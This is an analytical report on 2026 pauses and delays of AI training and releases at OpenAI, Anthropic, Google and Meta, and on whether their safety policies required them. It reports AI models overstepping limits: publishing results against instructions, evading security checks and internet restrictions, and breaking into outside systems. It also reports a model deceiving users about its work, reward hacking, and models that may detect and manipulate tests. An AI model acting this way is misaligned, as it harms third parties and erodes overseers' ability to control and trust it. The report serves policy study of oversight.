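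Anthropic had also planned for false alarms. If its analysis showed that a test had been too cautious, staff would design a new one and update the policy before training resumed. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

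Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied instead on rough predictions and observation. The new policy called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal at the time but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

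Dropping a number that nobody could measure was honest, but greater uncertainty is a reason for a wider margin, and outsiders cannot tell from an informal estimate whether the margin has shrunk. The same revision lengthened the interval for testing improvements made after initial training from three months to six. Anthropic said that frequent testing had left too little time for good testing. In the illustration above, that change alone would raise the necessary buffer from 11.2 to 15 points.

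### When does AI research count as automated?

The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to define than the one for weapons, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times. The danger is that AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems until safety work can no longer keep pace. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

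On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to its update log. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the risk from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced that risk. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on possible sabotage for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. As with ASL-3, it responded to doubt by taking a precaution while continuing to work.

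Two weeks later a new edition of the policy replaced both levels with a single threshold, whose definition then changed twice more.

| Version | In force from | When the threshold is met |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation. The trend "could lead" to greater acceleration. |
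| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The first route is unchanged. On the second, progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly, and the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration. |

The wording in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) could mean either doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 (2026) specifies the speed of progress, and a footnote explains the difference with an example.

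In a normal year, a developer might triple both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, which would multiply its effective compute by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which would multiply effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81.

This threshold is much higher than it sounds. Suppose automation doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rises ninefold in a year, while computing power still triples. The combined gain is 27 times, which is one and a half times the normal rate of progress. AI would have transformed the research, but the threshold would still not be met unless the models could also replace the entire research staff. To reach 81 times while computing power only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

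Anthropic publicly described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. But in the policy's changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to make the definition better reflect the company's intent.

Anthropic's July revision specified that the threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. For example, new ideas might become harder to find, so that progress without AI slows from its usual factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3, while AI tools restore it to 9. AI would then have doubled the rate, since progress without it would take two years to reach a factor of 9. The April wording could have covered this case, but the July wording excludes it because progress is no faster than it used to be.

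Anthropic argues that the threshold should identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend may continue if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution. The added comparison is also more practical, because a developer can at least estimate how fast the field moved in the past, while nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without AI.

The excluded case may still be dangerous. A company could come to rely on AI for most of its research, and its staff could lose the ability to check the work, while progress looked normal from outside. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage covers part of this danger, but crossing it does not trigger Anthropic's commitments to delay.

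The definition still leaves much to judgement. Anthropic must decide whether a doubling is "plausibly" due to automation, and the threshold covers progress it expects as well as progress it observes. Its November 2026 finding relied on both. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but version 3.4 does not add any, so there is no alert threshold below the one for the fastest-moving danger.

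### What weakens the tests

The measurement error in the formula is random, so repeated testing would reduce it. But several common faults in AI testing are systematic, and most of them make a model look less dangerous than it is.

Saturation occurs when models score so well on a test that it can no longer be used to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. In 2025 OpenAI reported that one of its standard tests of refusals was no longer useful for this reason. Its virology test had a related weakness. Even the older GPT-4o beat the average human score, so passing that mark could no longer serve as a warning. When tests lose their value in these ways, developers have to rely more on expert opinion. Anthropic was in that position by February 2026, when it called the assessments needed to rule out AI R&D-4 "more subjective than we would like".

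Elicitation is incomplete when testers fail to draw out a model's best performance. The model may refuse a dangerous question it could answer, or it may lack a tool that a determined attacker would supply. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It believed the effect was small.

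ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, was running some of its tests. The product stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on those questions fell below those of o3, an older model. If these had been the only tests, OpenAI might have concluded that the new product was less capable than o3.

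The buffer has to grow by the full size of an error of this kind. If poor elicitation hides five points of ability, the illustrative buffer has to grow from 11.2 to 16.2 points. Repeating the same weak test will not reveal the hidden ability, and published error margins do not account for it. OpenAI's margins for ChatGPT agent cover only the variation between attempts at the same problems, and the company warns that they can be too narrow when a test has few questions.

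Some faults raise the score. A model with web access may find the answers to a published test online and so look more capable than it is. After OpenAI removed more of these leaked answers, o3 scored lower on the protocol questions than the 43 per cent OpenAI had previously reported. A developer that corrects only the faults that raise scores will bias its decisions towards continuing.

Models that can recognise a test pose the hardest problem, because they could behave well or hide an ability only while being tested. In 2023 Anthropic treated this as a possibility for a future ASL-4 model. By July 2026 it was declining to guarantee that it could always show its models would not commit sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

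Automated research makes this worse, because AI systems may do much of the analysis behind their own risk assessments. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry consider whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence.

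## What did OpenAI stop in 2026, and did its written policy require it?

OpenAI stopped work on at least five occasions in 2026. It gave a capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework as the main reason for only one of these pauses, on 7 August, and even then it let some development of the model continue. Incidents led to three of the other pauses, and poor test results led to one.

| When | What stopped | What continued | What set it off | Written rule cited |
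|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Internal use of a long-running model | Other models | Incidents during internal use | None |
| Two weeks from July | Reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models meant for release, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Some research under tighter controls | The attack on Hugging Face | A general commitment, cited later |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Benchmarking, and work that met them | Possible Critical cyber capability | The Critical threshold |
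| Late September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Less capable models | An agent's unauthorised internet access | None |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training of its base model | Poor results on alignment tests | None |

### The long-running model

The first pause ended before outsiders heard of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, and OpenAI had given it to staff for limited, monitored use.

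In one case, the model's persistence led it to publish results outside the company despite instructions to post them only internally. In another, it led the model to evade a security check while looking for other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, so the company withdrew the model from internal use.

OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines a whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can together produce a result nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the misses minor. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account, but did not say how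 long the pause had lasted.

OpenAI cited no clause for the pause, and probably none applied. It lists long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among the risks it is still studying, and these have no thresholds. A model rated High for cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, but this model was only in limited use. The pause was therefore discretionary, and it dealt with a kind of failure the framework's pause clause does not cover.

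The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing and for explaining the episode in detail, but objected that the underlying fault remained, since the model would still get around its restrictions to finish a task when it could. This criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI had retrained the model as well as monitoring it. It became more convincing in September, when another OpenAI model evaded its internet restrictions.

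### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

On the day it published that account, OpenAI was dealing with a much more serious incident, its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to a research model it had never intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading released model at the time, was also involved and that OpenAI has since deactivated the research model.

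OpenAI stopped work in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that ran code for models in training. OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

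OpenAI's longest interruption was to reinforcement learning, which it paused for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the pause covered training related to Astra and its future versions.

OpenAI held back its largest RL run for longer, until 28 August. If that hold began right after the 20 July discovery, it lasted more than five weeks. It is unclear whether OpenAI interrupted a run in progress or postponed one, because it called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it.

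OpenAI has given several reasons for the two-week pause. On 18 August it cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra's cyber capability. It also stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, Axios reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a third reason in an interview that thezvi quotes, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down".

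The dates suggest that the incident came before the evaluations that raised the alarm about Astra. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause began in July, and OpenAI ran those evaluations in the few days before 7 August. The results may have prolonged the hold on the largest run, but they probably did not start the pause.

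In September OpenAI wrote that the pause had put "into action" its commitment to "respond appropriately", including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The commitment does not specify a capability, test or deadline. OpenAI could have kept it by taking a lesser step, so the commitment did not require the pause.

OpenAI appears to have done more than its policy required, even if its security controls were inadequate. The framework requires appropriate security controls during the development of a High model, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capability. An escape by its agents suggests that the controls fell short. But when OpenAI has reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing, the framework requires it to check that evidence and review the safeguards. It does not require OpenAI to stop training in the meantime.

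### The Astra decision of 7 August

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. Under the framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two criteria:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks from them, without human intervention.
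- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI could not rule out this level after its preliminary tests. Work on Astra could continue only if it met strengthened security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

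Much of the work continued. OpenAI kept benchmarking the model and said its new measures would allow "further development" to happen "safely and securely". By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of tasks remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI already required its new monitoring system for RL training and for evaluations with tools when the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the threshold finding, it also extended the requirement after 7 August to all use of Astra with tools. Unlike the July pauses, these restrictions followed directly from a judgement about capability.

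### Did the framework require a full halt?

OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra, although its clause for Critical models calls for it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The text allows a partial pause only if read leniently.

On the lenient reading, the halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had so far concluded only that Astra might have reached it. The framework has separate rules for that situation. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before making a formal finding. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework requires "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development. The steps announced on 7 August match those rules.

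A second argument supports the lenient reading even if Astra was already Critical. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable controls, and the strengthened requirements could be that specification, so work that met them could continue. Benchmarking is easier to defend, because it measures a model without improving it, and OpenAI needed the results to determine Astra's level.

The strict reading begins with the phrase "further development", which makes no exception for work done under good security. On 7 August OpenAI was still introducing its stricter controls. In posts from August and early September, it described many of them but never said it had specified a Critical standard. The framework lists security controls only for High. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so.

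OpenAI's precautionary High rating for ChatGPT agent in 2025 also supports the strict reading. The same approach would have given Astra a Critical rating on 7 August and triggered the halt.

The lenient reading fits the wording better for August, because the framework treats likely and confirmed cases separately. But that reading gives a company a reason to postpone a formal finding, since it can continue development under the milder rules until it makes one. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra was Critical, and it restarted its largest RL run four days before the confirmation. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that it delayed the finding to continue development, but the framework sets no deadline that would have prevented such a delay.

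After 1 September OpenAI could no longer rely on uncertainty about Astra's level, so its compliance depended on whether it had specified a Critical standard. There is some evidence that it had, since by 18 August it had defined stronger requirements for its research systems and applied the strictest level to Astra. If those requirements count as the standard, the two readings differ over at most eleven days of work, all of it under tightened controls. If they do not, OpenAI continued to develop a Critical model when its policy required it to stop.

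It is also unclear who made the decision. In its announcements about Astra, OpenAI does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or explain how it interpreted the halt clause.

Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown, which is accurate if it means the duty to protect a potentially Critical model during development. OpenAI's August decision was the closest it came to invoking a stop-work clause in 2026, because it named a threshold and acted on it, but it did not invoke the clause that halts development altogether.

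### Critical on 1 September, on sale from 3 September

When OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it published results from several tests:

- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score on what appears to be the same test as 5.5 per cent.
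- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, software that runs code in web browsers. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol while producing much less text. It also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

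OpenAI did not say which of the two criteria Astra had met, although its summary closely follows the one about finding unknown flaws. That criterion requires success in "many" critical systems without human intervention. The published examples cover only a few pieces of software, and OpenAI did not specify how much the experts helped. It may have withheld other evidence because details of successful attacks are dangerous to publish. The results make the rating plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it against the definition.

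In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also added automated filters, monitoring that can stop suspicious activity and limits on who could use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

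OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. In simulations without the usual cyber safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident when preparing Astra, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September to business customers with access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, and then to paying subscribers. According to the Free Press Journal, work on safeguards after the Hugging Face incident had delayed Astra by several weeks. The most severe rating in OpenAI's policy thus led to a delayed and restricted release. When OpenAI announced the rating, it had already restarted the largest training run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

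### The halt after 20 September

On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the company report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model.

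This was the broadest pause of the year, because it stopped evaluation and tool use as well as training. OpenAI planned to keep it in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. That was a cautious choice, because the training process already correctly penalised the behaviour and more training might have corrected it.

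The wider halt became public on 25 September. In its own report, OpenAI attributes the halt to the breach of 20 September, as do later accounts of the company's October statement. A few hours before the halt became public, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Condon reported the two announcements together, which could suggest that the government incidents caused the halt.

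OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions, so one of the assumptions behind continuing no longer held. This comes close to a stop-work trigger, but no published rule required OpenAI to stop when such an assumption failed. Eight days after the incident, the company still described full safety cases for training as an aspiration.

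The Preparedness Framework's requirement for safeguards during the development of Critical models was a stronger basis for the pause. If the paused models included versions of Astra, continuing to train them behind controls with a known gap would have been hard to reconcile with that requirement. OpenAI did not cite it, so the pause was discretionary according to the company's stated reasons, although the policy may have left it little choice.

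The incident was also an early test of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, which covers both training runs and evaluations (Forlini, 2026). In September the run failed to stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

That is five times the limit, if the rule applied. The rule covers only likely violations of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI may not have classified this alert as one. Either way, a clear deadline did not prevent confusion over a single run, although stopping one run is a much smaller decision than halting a company's most advanced training.

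OpenAI later said the pause lasted eleven days. It resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Eleven days earlier was 20 September, when OpenAI had stopped only the affected run. If the wider halt began when OpenAI announced it, it lasted about six days, and other advanced training continued for about five days after the incident.

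During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They found further weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. The public learned of the restart about three weeks later, from a 23 October statement described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). When the pause began, OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

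### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI disclosed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned for October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal two reasons, which thezvi quotes. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

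OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case from the models it had paused the week before. It stopped only Astra's release, and hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and develop later GPT-6 models from it.

On CNBC, Altman called the decision "normal course" and said OpenAI was not releasing the model because it would not have been good for users. That sounds like ordinary quality control, whereas the Journal reported the decision as a response to safety concerns. Both accounts can be true, since users don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve the model, so the episode reveals little about what the company would do with a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

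OpenAI could have justified the decision under its policy. A model rated Critical needs safeguards against its own misaligned actions before release. One way to show that these safeguards are adequate is to show that the model reliably follows instructions, and the test results would have undermined that argument. But the available accounts don't mention a capability rating for GPT-6.1 Astra or a clause of the framework, so the decision to shelve the model counts as discretionary.

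### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has published one useful figure, an estimate on 18 August that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it was checking. The share varied considerably between types of work, and it is measured against the monitored activity, not OpenAI's total computing power. Altman said more generally that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring.

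OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios noted that the limits would prevent some businesses and government agencies from using the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, at a time when attacks using AI were increasing.

On 30 November OpenAI said that the September pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard. It did not quantify the loss. The wider halt was short, and Astra was already on sale when it began, so the immediate damage may have been modest. OpenAI nevertheless called for common industry standards so that companies spending longer on testing and security do not lose ground to faster rivals.

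## What have Anthropic, Google and Meta held back, and on what grounds?

Anthropic also stopped or delayed work several times in 2026 without ever citing a pause clause. It withheld a model because of its hacking ability, halted some tests and training after its models broke into real organisations' systems, and in November put off training its next model although nothing had gone wrong. In June a government order, which Anthropic opposed, took two of its models offline. Google and Meta each held back a model too, but much less is public about their reasons.

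### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview that the model would probably be unusually capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before giving staff wide access, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help.

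Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public. It gave about 50 vetted partners access for defensive security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*.

In the system card, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic wrote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. For the dangers it does cover, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and it expected the risk from new biological and chemical weapons to stay low even after a general release. Anthropic could probably have sold the model to anyone and still complied with the policy.

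A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, contains two interpretations of that sentence in the system card. One is that the policy failed to hold back a dangerous model, and the other is that the model posed a specific threat the policy was never meant to address. The second is fairer to Anthropic, but it still means that a policy on catastrophic risk requires nothing when a model can break into most of the world's computers.

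The policy required Anthropic to publish an account of how such a capable model changed its assessment of risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company did so too late. Whether it was late depends on when the model was first deployed. If it was, Anthropic broke a reporting rule, but following that rule would not have kept the model off the market.

Anthropic gave the public access on 9 June by releasing Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block high-risk requests. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

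Four months overstates the delay, because it counts from February, when staff had only an early version, and includes the weeks of testing that any new model needs before it goes on sale. Nine weeks passed between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5, which is still longer than OpenAI held back its largest training run in the summer.

### The government order against Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the more powerful version without cyber safeguards. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and complied by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

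Early accounts attributed the order to the White House, but Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) attributes it to the Commerce Department. The article also reports Anthropic's later explanation that researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic argued that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could find without such a method. It warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

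Fable 5 returned on 30 June, but Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic did not choose the suspension and its policy did not call for it, so it was neither a discretionary pause nor an invocation of the policy. The same month, OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

### Faulty training tasks and the summer incidents

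In reinforcement learning, a badly made practice task, or "environment", lets the model earn a high score by cheating. In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding needless disclaimers to score well on honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

By spring, staff were producing environments faster than they could check them. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria, which Anthropic has not published, before returning to its old job.

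These efforts did not prevent more serious incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and an outside tester had left internet access on by mistake. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

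Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what it changed before restarting. A new monitor blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to have the model try to break out under close supervision before the real test begins.

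By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them or a better monitor was ready.

Anthropic had some evidence that training, and not just testing, needed attention. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and gave advice on biological weapons to score well with an automated grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Anthropic only suspects that faulty environments caused the July break-ins, and the experiment does not prove it, but the results suggest that training was a sensible thing to pause.

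The company did not cite any clause of its policy. It described such pacing as "a series of decisions that prioritize safety over speed", which nearly defines a discretionary pause.

Anthropic's pause of "several weeks" was apparently longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, but it covered only the riskier environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of the two companies, "Neither is stopping". In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

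### The delay of 30 November

Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

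The company moved more than 100 additional employees to this work, including senior technical leaders. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, but he gave no test for deciding that.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably sets Anthropic back less than that suggests, because it can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning while it waits.

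Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, its safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. At first, this had little effect on customers, since the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Unreleased models had also been used in research. Business Standard reported that Anthropic disclosed on the day of the essay that some of them had helped develop an algorithm relevant to future encryption standards.

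The third step was a trial rule for models that help build their successors. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because the wait keeps self-improvement from speeding up out of control. He wants Congress to require a longer wait.

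If Anthropic finished such a model every ten weeks, a 14-day delay would keep its newest model out of this research for a fifth of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over it. The delay mainly gives Anthropic time to study the new model. In February it allowed itself 24 hours for that before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, although that review delayed nearly all internal use and the new rule covers only one kind.

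The rule also relies on Anthropic's own distinction between alignment research and work that makes models more capable. Better methods for training a model to follow instructions, for example, could count as alignment research and also make the next model more capable.

### Did the policy require any of the November steps?

Anthropic's delay appears not to have been a response to its finding that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. The company announced that finding on 10 November, but according to Tech Trenches, its stock-market filing of 26 October already said that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training "for more than a month".

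The policy's two commitments to delay would also have been hard to invoke, because both depend on strong evidence about competitors. Amodei's remark that companies are a few months apart suggests that a clear lead is unlikely. Anthropic's looser assurance that it "would strongly consider" a pause fits the November delay well, but it leaves the choice to management.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive calls the steps "voluntary and unilateral". They were discretionary.

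In the same essay he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. This position is consistent with a six-week delay, which slows one company without stopping it. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe safe development was impossible, "we would stop".

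That promise is firmer than anything in the company's policy, but it applies only if Anthropic's own beliefs change. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that covered every relevant party, including China.

### Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). It is unclear whether the restriction was due to the approval that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires before general release or was part of an ordinary staged release.

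If caution slowed Google, it did not do so for long. Freedom Bunker reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last less than two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay.

Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay on 15 September while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay supports part of his case, since it shows that a company can hold back its own model without an agreement, but it does not stop a rival from releasing one.

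Google and Meta both had security incidents like Anthropic's. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a Meta Muse model that broke into another company during a misconfigured test, and a Google Gemini model that broke into three companies in May. Google disclosed its incident only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. When Nolan compared the industry's responses on 2 September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had revealed they had paused training.

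### Suspicions about motive

Critics of Anthropic disagree about what it is trying to gain. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei wants regulation that only large developers can afford, which would shut out newcomers. His complaint is mainly about the laws Amodei proposes, and Anthropic could be sincere about the training delay even if Le Pogam is right about those laws.

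Nathan Calvin of Encode accuses Anthropic of racing ahead while talking about caution. His evidence includes computing deals worth $500 billion, the company's use of Claude to lead 26 per cent of its internal research, and its backing for a federal bill that he says would weaken stricter state laws. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos.

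Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm the November delay, because only Anthropic knows the original start date and will know the new one. It notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. It still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in the October filing would carry legal risk. The filing also presented the delay to investors as a risk, which would be an unusual way to promote it.

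A delay with commercial motives would still be real, but less dependable. If Anthropic slows down partly because customers, recruits and investors reward caution, it has less reason to slow down when they want a faster product.

### Restraint without a clause

Anthropic's record can be read as evidence that restraint does not depend on written rules. The company withheld Mythos even though its policy would have allowed a release, and delayed its next model even though no commitment applied. A manager who cares about safety can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when drafting the policy.

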